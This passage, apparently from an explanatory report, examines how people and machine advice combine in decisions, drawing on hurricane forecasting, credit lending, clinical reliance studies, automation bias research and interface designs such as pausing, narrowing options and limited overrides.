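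### Weather forecasters and extreme storms

Weather forecasting is a better test of whether people handle unusual conditions well, because forecasters make frequent predictions and learn the outcome within days. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center predict each storm's position and maximum wind speed every six hours, up to five days ahead. They first look at the output of many models, including physics-based models, averages of several models and, since 2025, AI models.

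People add little accuracy to routine forecasts of a storm's path. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that the National Hurricane Center's Atlantic track forecasts from 2023 to 2025 were about as accurate as the best averages of models. In 2025 the forecasters beat those averages, but Google DeepMind's AI model was slightly more accurate than the forecasters up to 72 hours ahead. The Center's forecasts were also more consistent from one update to the next, which matters for planning evacuations.

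According to Cangialosi and colleagues, forecasters' official predictions of rapid storm strengthening were better than the models' predictions. Such cases are rare and dangerous, and they were unusually common in the Atlantic in 2025. For wind speed in general, however, Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the DeepMind model was the most accurate at most forecast periods in 2025, and the official forecast came second. An average over all storms would have hidden the forecasters' advantage in the cases where a mistake could kill the most people.

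Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025, is the clearest example of forecasters doing better than models in an unusual case. In Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a Hurricane Center specialist reports that forecasters predicted winds of 125 knots over western Jamaica five days before landfall, when Melissa was a tropical storm with winds of 40 knots. The winds reached 160 knots, much higher than forecast, but the forecasters' errors in wind speed were smaller than those of every model up to 96 hours ahead. The DeepMind model predicted Melissa's path as well as the forecasters did, or slightly better.

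Both accounts come from the Hurricane Center, and Melissa is only one storm. The forecasters also had all the models' predictions, so their success shows only what people can add to models. Rapid strengthening is rare but not new to them, and Reinhart credits a decade of progress in forecasting it.

Forecasters' advantage may not last. As of 6 September 2026, the DeepMind model had been about as accurate as the official wind-speed forecasts that season, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Both were less accurate than an automated combination called HCCA, which weights models by their past performance and corrects their biases. These are again averages over all storms, so forecasters could still be more accurate on the rapidly strengthening ones.

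Record-breaking weather is a harder test for AI models because it lies outside their training data. Zhang and colleagues compared three leading AI models with a physics-based model from the European weather centre. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models were more accurate on wind, and two of the three were more accurate on temperature at most time horizons. For record-breaking weather alone, the physics-based model was more accurate on heat, cold and wind at nearly every horizon.

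The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low in record heat and too high in record cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped near the old extremes. The models also predicted too few records. A warning system that relied on an AI model to forecast a record would therefore miss many of them, much as a review band misses an applicant with a misleadingly low score. Comparing several AI models wouldn't fully solve this, because they tended to make mistakes on the same events.

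Judging models only on events that turned out to be extreme can favour a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected cases where the forecast, rather than the actual weather, broke the record, and the physics-based model still did better. Fast Company Middle East notes that developers have improved the AI models since that test, although the models still learn from past weather. Results also vary by event. In a 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues cite research in which AI models predicted the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than the physics-based model on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

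This comparison was between computer models and included no human forecasters. The model that better predicted record weather uses equations for how air and heat move, which still apply on the hottest day ever measured. Lenders have no comparable equations for borrowers. A lender might build a simple model of how job losses affect repayment, but the result would depend heavily on its assumptions.

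People can also find the information that models lack. In September 2025, models predicted different paths for Hurricane Imelda because Hurricane Humberto was nearby, so the Hurricane Center sent aircraft around both storms on the same flights to collect more data for the models. Similarly, a loan officer can phone an applicant to ask about an unfamiliar source of income.

Novelty alone doesn't give people an advantage over a model. Merchants at the car-parts chain improved forecasts for new products, probably because they remembered similar ones, and hurricane forecasters had studied rapid strengthening for years. A loan officer who has worked only during steady growth may lack relevant experience of a recession, just as the model may lack relevant data.

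### Keeping people in reserve

A lender that wants people to take over in a crisis needs far more staff than in a normal year. The bank described earlier receives 1,000 applications a day, and its officers have time to review 180. It automatically approves 150 applicants with a predicted risk of 6%. Suppose a recession raises their true risk to 18%. With the same costs as before, approving each one now costs 1.8 on average, refusing costs 0.82, and a review by an officer who makes no mistakes costs 0.5. Reviewing all 150 would save 195 a day compared with approving them, but the officers would have to handle 330 applications instead of 180.

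The bank could save 147 of that without more reviews if its risk committee lowered the approval threshold so that the software refused all 150. Only a few people would need to understand that the old scores are too low. But the bank would then turn away 123 good borrowers a day.

Extra officers could save those borrowers, but the bank would have to pay the officers in good years too. If the 0.5 cost of a review is entirely wages, enough officers for 150 more reviews a day would cost 75 a day. In the recession they would save 123 a day compared with refusing everyone. With no other work in normal times, they would pay for themselves only if recession conditions lasted at least 61% of the time. The calculation leaves out the harm to refused applicants, but it shows why a lender is unlikely to keep idle staff and why reserve officers would need other useful work.

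Car lenders seem to have had few underwriters to spare in 2020. Khoei estimates that they reduced the automated share of loans by just 2.6 percentage points. She explains that existing underwriters were already busy, new ones need a long time to develop judgement, and even experienced recruits must learn a lender's policies and dealer relationships. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to give the work to.

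The 2.6-point estimate is doubtful. Khoei elsewhere describes the automated share as remarkably stable, and she labels the estimate in her table as a change at the fully automated lenders, which couldn't have moved loans to human review. Near the cutoffs at Nissan and Volkswagen, her figures imply that the automated share rose from about 28% before the pandemic to 41% afterwards. None of these figures suggests a large move towards human review.

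Automation can also weaken the skills of the people who remain. An officer who sees only the files in the review band gets little practice with ordinary applicants, whom she would have to assess if the model failed. She may also be slow to notice that ordinary applicants have changed. Hurricane forecasters avoid this by issuing a full forecast for every storm, even when a model would do just as well. They made 240 forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025, a quiet year by that measure. The routine forecasts may be worth the effort as practice for storms like Melissa.

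A bank could copy this by giving officers a random sample of ordinary applications and recording their decisions without acting on them. The officers would stay in practice without adding bad overrides, and might notice changes before they appeared in the repayment data. But the bank would struggle to know which officers to rely on in a crisis. Sudjianto, Kosoff and Bridgers, writing in American Banker during the 2020 downturn, argued that good credit models are hard to tell from bad ones while the economy is expanding, because loans are easier to repay. Loan officers are hard to judge for the same reason, since one who approves nearly everyone can have a good record until a recession.

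## How well people use a machine's advice

Loan officers usually see the model's score, whether they are reviewing ordinary applications or have taken over from the model in a crisis. Field records rarely show how well they use it, because lenders observe repayment only on the loans they approve (the "selective labels" problem). In an experiment, researchers can choose cases with known answers and measure the accuracy of the person alone, the machine alone and the two together.

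### What 106 experiments found

For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept 74 of the 5,126 papers they found, choosing those that reported how well people did alone, the machine alone, and the two together. These papers gave 370 results from 106 experiments. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output.

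The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. The standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary.

On average, the combinations of people and machines did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). For example, if people averaged 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would average 76.4% with the machine's help, while the better of the two alone would average 78.7%.

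The average hides large differences between experiments. The table shows *g* measured against the better partner, so a positive number means synergy.

| Experiments | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Machine better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than machine | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
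| Creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The fake-review and bird experiments described earlier fit this pattern. In both, participants saw the machine's prediction, and in some cases also saw how accurate it was on items of that type. The machine was equally accurate on the two tasks. On hotel reviews, people were barely better than chance and would have done better to accept every prediction. On bird photographs, they were more accurate than the machine, and the combination was more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at telling when the machine is wrong.

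The difference between decision tasks and creative tasks is less certain. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the meta-analysis, lists demand forecasting among the decision tasks and says that on creative work, combinations often beat both the person and the machine working alone. But only 34 results came from creative tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance. Combinations did do better on creative tasks than on decisions, possibly because creative work has some parts that suit people, such as having the idea, and others that suit machines, such as filling in routine text. In most decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision. Only three experiments gave them separate parts in advance, too few to show whether this helps.

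Showing people the machine's confidence, or an explanation of its prediction, made no detectable difference on average. That doesn't rule out benefits in some settings. In the microloan experiments, for example, evaluators gained from having both explanations and rich data. The results varied far more than chance would produce, so the overall average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any one workplace.

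The newer *AutoAnalysis* covers generative AI. Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers, and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves. Across 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people alone, by an average *g* of 0.53. Only 54 experiments also tested the machine alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, with an average *g* of −0.35. This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone. Experiments that divided the work between person and machine had better results on both measures. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat these patterns as ideas for future experiments.

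### Correcting errors and spoiling right answers

Suppose a machine is right about 85 of 100 loan applications. An officer reviews them all, corrects 4 of its 15 errors and wrongly overrules 6 of its correct answers. That leaves 83 correct decisions (85 + 4 − 6), two fewer than the machine would have made alone, even though the officer could describe to her manager four errors she corrected.

The officer does have some ability to spot errors, since she reversed 27% of the machine's wrong answers and only 7% of its right ones. But the machine gave almost six right answers for each wrong one, so she would have to reverse 40% of its wrong answers to correct as many errors as she introduced. If the machine were right 95 times out of 100, reversing 7% of its right answers would introduce between six and seven errors, and there would be only five to correct. An officer who improves on a weak model's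 decisions can therefore make a strong model's decisions worse, even if her ability to spot errors stays the same.

Campagner and colleagues sort cases into eight reliance patterns by whether the person's first answer, the machine's advice and the final answer were each right. The table lists their names for the patterns and the counts from the study of knee scans.

| First answer | Machine | Final answer | Reliance pattern | Knee scans |
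|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 947 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 202 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | 46 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 238 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
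| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 82 |

Synergy requires a person's final answers to be right more often than both the machine's answers and the person's own first answers. The radiologists' final answers improved only on their first answers. They corrected 47 of their own errors and changed 32 of their right answers to wrong ones. Their final answers were right in 203 cases where the machine was wrong, but wrong in 249 cases where it was right, so the machine alone would have been right 46 more times.

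These tests also account for people who change their minds when the machine agrees with them. Doctors reading spinal X-rays did this 26 times, 10 times for the better and 16 for the worse. They still achieved synergy because they settled 83 of their 97 disagreements with the machine correctly. With the machine's advice they were 88% accurate, compared with 79% for the doctors alone and 78% for the machine alone.

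### Do strong machines discourage correction?

There was no synergy in four of the seven clinical studies, and in all four the machine was more accurate than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and argue that a machine's strong advantage can discourage people from correcting it, so its remaining errors get through.

Their counts point to a different explanation. The table shows how often doctors kept their first answer when the machine disagreed.

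| Study | Doctors alone | Machine alone | Right answers kept against wrong advice | Wrong answers kept against right advice | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 91% | 84% | No |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 86% | 59% | No |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 85% | 63% | No |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 85% | 66% | No |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 78% | 66% | Yes |
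| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 64% | 23% | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 90% | 19% | Yes |

In the four studies without synergy, doctors kept at least 85% of their right answers when the machine was wrong, so they don't seem to have deferred to it much. They lost accuracy because they also kept most of their wrong answers when the machine was right. The endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions gave up right answers much more often, but they gained more accuracy by accepting good advice than they lost by accepting bad advice.

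A dominance trap may still exist in other settings. The doctors in these studies all committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, and someone who sees the machine's answer first may never form their own. A proper test would give similar people machines of different accuracy, which these seven separate studies didn't do.

### Automation bias

Accepting wrong advice doesn't prove automation bias, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone abandons a correct first answer for the machine's wrong one. By that measure, the rate in the seven clinical studies ranged from 9% for knee scans to 36% for colorectal lesions. The highest rate occurred in a study with synergy, so a team can have automation bias and still gain from the machine.

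The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. People with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. A bank creates the same kind of extra effort when it requires a written reason for every override of its model but none for agreeing with it.

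The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on realistic tasks, and other studies of that kind found only weak evidence of it. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the advice. Experts may also be better at spotting errors, so the comparison doesn't show how much motivation matters.

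### Algorithm aversion

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named algorithm aversion in a paper reporting their experiments. Some participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, some watched a person, some watched both and some watched neither. They then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

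The three researchers found this in five studies, but it doesn't mean that people distrust algorithms in general. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Both results can be true if people start out trusting algorithms and then judge their mistakes harshly.

People who ignore a machine's advice may ignore advice from anyone. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used a design that can separate this general resistance from distrust of machines. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a target in an imaginary military scenario. Each cadet then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The clinical studies had no human adviser for comparison, so the doctors'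 stubbornness may not have been algorithm aversion.

Kahn and two colleagues repeated, with cadets, an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn had run on members of the public in nine countries and published in 2024. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets' training may be the reason, but they differ from the public in other ways, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

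### Missing rare errors

People also find it hard to stay alert for rare mistakes. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people operate a simple flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. For some participants the system's reliability stayed the same, and for others it alternated between high and low. Participants whose system had constant reliability missed many more of the faults that it failed to report.

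Later research supports this result. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that studies consistently found more automation bias when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which recruiters did worse at screening CVs because they trusted a high-performing AI system too much.

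A loan officer who reads 100 files a day will see about 15 errors from a machine that is 85% accurate, but only one from a machine that is 99% accurate. With the more accurate machine, she gets little practice at recognising errors and has every reason to expect it to be right about the next file. This weakens a common argument for keeping people involved, noted by Vaccaro and colleagues, that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents rare but serious errors.

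### Learning from feedback

Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people little chance to learn when the machine was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 papers for *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and were never told the right answers. Only 10 papers included at least one condition with such feedback.

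Thirty cases aren't many to learn from, even with feedback. Suppose a machine is right 85% of the time and a person 80%, and their errors are independent. Over 30 cases, the person has about a 37% chance of doing at least as well as the machine. If she does, she could reasonably conclude that she doesn't need its advice. Learning which kinds of case the machine gets wrong would take even longer.

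Berger and colleagues found that synergy tended to be higher in experiments with feedback, where the average *g* was 0.12, than in those without, where it was −0.17. The evidence for this difference was weak. It was stronger among experiments that explained the machine's predictions:

| Experiments with explanations | Results | Average *g* against the better partner | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
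| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Explanations may help more when people learn the outcomes, because an explanation can sound convincing whether or not the prediction is right. A participant who gets this feedback can discover, for example, that the machine is often wrong about hotel reviews when its explanation rests on a single word. Without feedback, an explanation may make wrong advice more persuasive. This could also be why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect of explanations in 2024, since averaging experiments with and without feedback would hide the difference between them.

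But none of the 74 studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The pattern still held when Berger and colleagues controlled for the other features in the meta-analysis one at a time. In three studies with data on each decision, they also found that participants learned to follow a machine that was better than they were, but only when the cases offered useful clues about whom to trust.

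Feedback at work is often worse than in a laboratory. Loan officers get it late and only on the loans they approved. Demand planners get it quickly but still raise many forecasts they should have lowered. If Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey are right, seeing a machine's errors can also put people off using it, even when it predicts better than they do.

### A banker's final say

Synergy is a narrow measure of success. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that nobody can calculate it until the outcomes are known, and that it doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time needed to achieve it. A team that is right 52% of the time achieves synergy if its members, working alone, are right 50% and 51% of the time. Synergy also doesn't measure whether anyone acts on the team's advice.

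Yang and colleagues studied how well bankers used a machine's advice at a large German savings bank, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict defaults, and it predicted correctly for 73% of new loans. In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the machine's risk rating. The bankers made the final decision on whether to recommend each loan, and earned money for correct recommendations.

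The bankers' final recommendations differed from the machine's 30% of the time and were on average 3 percentage points less accurate. There were so few bankers that this difference could easily be chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the bankers improved the advice, though they may have made it somewhat worse.

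The researchers then offered ten of the loans to customers visiting two branches, and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. Customers had 100 euros to invest in each loan, and at least one in ten would receive the real result of one of their decisions. All customers decided once without advice and again after receiving it. One group got the machine's advice. Another got the bankers' most common advice for each loan, described as coming from a banker who had worked with AI. A third got the same advice with no mention of AI.

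Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice if they knew a banker had worked on it with the AI than if it came from the AI alone. On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time with a banker involved and 68% without. Hiding the AI's part made no detectable difference. Customers did not seem to believe that two advisers were more accurate than one. A follow-up online experiment with 100 participants suggested that people felt more emotional trust in advice that involved a person. The effect was concentrated in the riskier loans.

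In this case the extra trust helped, because both sets of advice were right about seven of the ten loans. Suppose a banker's involvement leads customers to switch to the recommended choice in 15.5 of every 100 decisions. If the advice is right 70% of the time, they gain about 11 right decisions and lose about 5. If it is right only 40% of the time, they gain about 6 and lose about 9. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about unreliable AI, because a banker's name can make customers trust the advice more without improving it.

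## Designing the screen and the division of work

The German bank's customers followed the same advice more often when they knew that a banker had worked on it. The layout of a loan officer's screen can also change her decisions, even if the model and the applicants stay the same. Before designing the screen, the bank has to decide which parts of the work she will do.

### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It builds on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. The lending examples in the table are illustrations.

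| Level | What the computer does | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer works from the paper file |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen offers every loan amount and term |
| 3 | Narrows the list | The screen offers three amounts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | "Refuse" |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | One click sends the refusal |
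| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | The refusal goes out at 5 pm unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | She gets a list of the day's refusals |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | She can look up a refusal |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it | She hears only about unusual refusals |
| 10 | Acts without involving anyone | Nobody at the bank follows individual cases |

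A system can automate each stage of a decision to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A bank might let software fetch credit records and calculate scores without asking anyone, but only let it recommend a decision. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effects on people's workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency and skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

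People can keep control even at a high level of automation. Gmail puts messages in the spam folder automatically, but recipients can move them back and change how it treats later mail from the same sender.

### When to act, ask or wait

A system can also change its level of automation from one moment to the next. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research assistant that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. A classifier, first trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted the calendar. LookOut then opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected value.

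Suppose that opening the calendar by hand takes 10 seconds, closing an unwanted one also takes 10, and answering a question takes 3. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the calendar, the user spends an average of 10*p* seconds when LookOut waits, 10(1 − *p*) when it acts and 3 when it asks. LookOut should therefore wait when *p* is below 30%, act when it is above 70%, and ask in between.

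These thresholds depend on what the user is doing. If she is concentrating hard, an unwanted window might waste 30 seconds of her time and a question 6 seconds. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that she wants the window is below 60%, ask if it is between 60% and 80%, and open the window only above 80%. The range for asking is similar to a lender's review band, except that the harm from interrupting a person changes from minute to minute.

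Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before they wanted help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. LookOut also gave partial help when it was unsure, such as showing the relevant week when it couldn't work out the time of a meeting. A loan system could similarly refer one odd deposit to an officer instead of the whole file. Horvitz explains the design but doesn't compare people's work with and without it.

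### Dividing work by case, step or time

A review band divides work by case, since the software decides some applications and officers decide others.

BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to small businesses, divides the work by step. A loan officer visits the business and might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal. A statistical model turns the officer's information into a risk score. A credit committee then sets the amount and the term, while headquarters sets the interest rate. Each does something the others can't easily do, but a mistake in the sales estimate affects every later step.

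A car and its driver can divide the work by time. The car might steer itself on the motorway and hand over to the driver at the exit. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) contrasts this arrangement, called traded control, with shared control, in which the driver and the car steer together. Traded control is weakest at the handover, because the driver may not have been watching the road. A bank that brings loan officers back in a recession has the same problem, but over months.

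The timing of a handover can also depend on the person's condition. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) reviews the history of this idea, called adaptive automation, and methods for classifying an operator's state. Systems that send fewer files to a tired reviewer apply the same principle.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A loan officer who sees the model's recommendation to refuse before forming her own view may look for reasons to agree with it. If she has to record her view first, she will notice any disagreement. The bank also gets a record of her unaided decisions, which it needs to learn where she is better than the model.

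Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested this order in a trial with BancaMia's credit committees. For four months, committees at eight branches handled each application in one of three ways, chosen at random. They decided without a score, had the score from the start, or made a provisional decision knowing they would see the score immediately afterwards.

Without a score, committees left 11% of applications undecided. They passed these to a regional manager or sent the loan officer to collect more information, and both were expensive. Scores cut the undecided share by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42%.

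Most of this improvement happened before anyone saw a score. Committees that had to decide before seeing the score decided a share of applications 3.9 percentage points higher than committees without scores. Seeing the score raised the difference to 5.2 points. The model used information that was already in the file, so Paravisini and Schoar concluded that the prospect of a score gave members a stronger incentive to use what they knew. By the third month, committees decided as many applications without scores as with them, probably because they had learned to guess the scores.

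Committees spent 4.7 minutes on an application without a score and about 0.8 minutes more with one. Making a provisional decision first added no detectable time beyond that.

The procedure is practical, but the trial doesn't show that it corrects mistakes. Default rates didn't differ detectably between the procedures, and committees almost never revised a provisional decision after seeing the score. They also refused only 0.3% of the applicants they decided on without a score, because loan officers had already screened out the weak ones.

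Committing to an answer before seeing advice can lead people to keep a wrong judgement as well as a right one. The doctors in the clinical studies also answered first, and many then kept wrong answers despite good advice.

If the model is much better than the person, it may be better to show its answer first. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), people predicted pupils' percentile ranks on a maths test. People who saw a model's forecasts first gave final forecasts that differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who forecast unaided. Seeing the model's forecasts seems to have prevented very large errors.

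### Pausing before accepting

A forced pause gives someone time to form a view before the advice arrives. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this on 199 online participants with a task that needs no expertise. They looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate.

A simulated AI system suggested answers, and the researchers made it miss the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the system was processing the image, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or answered first and could then revise. The table combines the last three designs and covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

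| | No advice | Advice at once | Wait, click or answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

The slower designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but hardly changed their overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, people with the slower designs seem to have done worse when the advice was right, getting about 67% correct instead of 72%. When the advice was wrong, they still did much worse than people who answered the same questions without advice. The three slower designs gave similar results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of waiting from that of clicking or answering first.

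For a bank that reviews 180 files a day, a 30-second pause on each would take 90 minutes of staff time. If officers judged each file first and the screen paused only when they disagreed with the model, 30 disagreements a day would lead to 15 minutes of pauses. But officers who see the same pause every day may learn to look away until it ends.

### Narrowing the options

A person given a machine's recommendation has to work out when to trust it. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* by removing the options the machine rated lowest and making the person choose among the rest.

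They tested the idea with a game in which players fight a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. Each turn, the player picks one burning square to put out. An AI agent rates every burning square from 0 to 1, and the player may choose only squares rated within a set margin of the highest rating. Suppose four squares have ratings of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.3. With a margin of 0.1, the player can choose between the first two. With a margin of 0, the agent effectively makes the decision, and with a margin of 1, the player can pick any burning square. The system also adds a little randomness to the ratings, which makes it easier to search for the best margin.

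In the experiment, 1,600 online participants played 16,000 games with many different margins. At the best margin, around 0.1, they scored 29.65% better than people with a free choice and 2.31% better than the agent alone, on a measure based on how many squares caught fire. This is synergy, even though the agent was far better at the game than unaided people. Straitouri and colleagues picked the best margin after comparing many, so luck may account for part of the small gain over the agent.

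Choosing from a shorter list shouldn't take longer, but finding the right margin requires many decisions whose results are known. A game's result is known within minutes, while a lender would wait months or years to learn the result of a loan.

Narrowing the options makes more sense for loan amounts or repayment terms, where several options may be reasonable, than for a choice between approving and refusing, where removing one option automates the decision. Narrowing can also exclude the right answer in a broken-leg case. For example, if an applicant's only client has gone bankrupt, the officer may need to refuse a loan that the model rates as excellent. Straitouri and colleagues call their game a toy task and recommend testing the method on real tasks.

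### Allowing changes within limits

Planners and officers may reject a model if they can't change its answers. Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether a small amount of control would make people more willing to use a model. In the maths-test experiment, participants learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

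Only 32% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. The share rose to 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. In a second study, with 816 online participants, the size of the limit hardly mattered. With a limit of either 10 or 5 percentiles, 71% of people chose the model, compared with 68% with a limit of 2 and 47% when they could change nothing.

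In a third study, 818 online participants tried one method, learned how well they did, and then chose a method for a second round of forecasts. The study measured their accuracy after this feedback.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
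| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in ability. Forecasts with limited changes were no more accurate than the model's alone, within the margin of chance. Allowing limited changes led people to accept the model without making its forecasts much worse. In the first round, people whose changes were limited were about as satisfied as people without a limit.

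Limiting the size of changes takes no extra time, but it can block the most useful ones. In demand forecasting, planners' large changes were more often in the right direction than their small ones. A strict limit would allow a planner to make small changes but stop her from making the large one needed when a major customer leaves. Dietvorst and colleagues recognise that tight limits may not help when forecasters have important information that the model lacks. A company could keep the limit for ordinary changes and allow larger ones when the planner can document a specific event.

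The lenders with the credit slider were professionals, but that trial gave them more discretion and didn't test a limit.

### Giving a reason for an override

Requiring a written reason for each override can stop an officer from acting on a vague feeling, and it lets the bank learn which kinds of reason turn out to be good. But the extra effort can discourage good overrides.

Requiring a written reason for each override improves accuracy only if it prevents more bad overrides than good ones. Suppose an officer reviewing 100 files corrects 4 of a machine's errors but changes 6 of its right answers to wrong ones, a net loss of 2. If the rule prevents 3 of the bad overrides and 1 of the good ones, she corrects 3 errors and adds 3, which makes her as accurate as the machine. If it prevents 3 of each, she corrects 1 and adds 3, so the net loss is still 2. At two minutes per reason, explaining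 10 overrides takes 20 minutes.

The evidence on this rule is indirect. At the Zhejiang lender, some kinds of written comment were associated with more profitable overrides. But every officer could write comments, so the data don't show what happens when a bank requires them. The demand planners' notes were too haphazard to be useful.

Officers may also worry about blame. Paravisini and Schoar point out that a committee can use the score to defend a loan that later defaults, which might discourage members from relying on private information that contradicts it. A bank can reduce this imbalance by asking the officer for a one-line reason on every file before she sees the recommendation, so that disagreeing with it requires no extra writing.

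### Test cases in the queue

A bank can measure officers' attention by adding files whose answer it already knows. It might take a past borrower's file, add a zero to her income so that the model's score is much too low, and see whether the officer notices.

Suppose an officer gets two such files a day and catches 28 of 40 in a month. Her success rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 84%, so the bank shouldn't rank officers on one month's results. At six minutes per file, the tests take 12 minutes a day.

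These tests measure how carefully she reads a file, but not how well she interviews people, since the applicants are invented and she can't phone them. Because of selective labels, the bank has few old files for testing wrongful refusals. It must also make sure that a test file never leads to a real loan.

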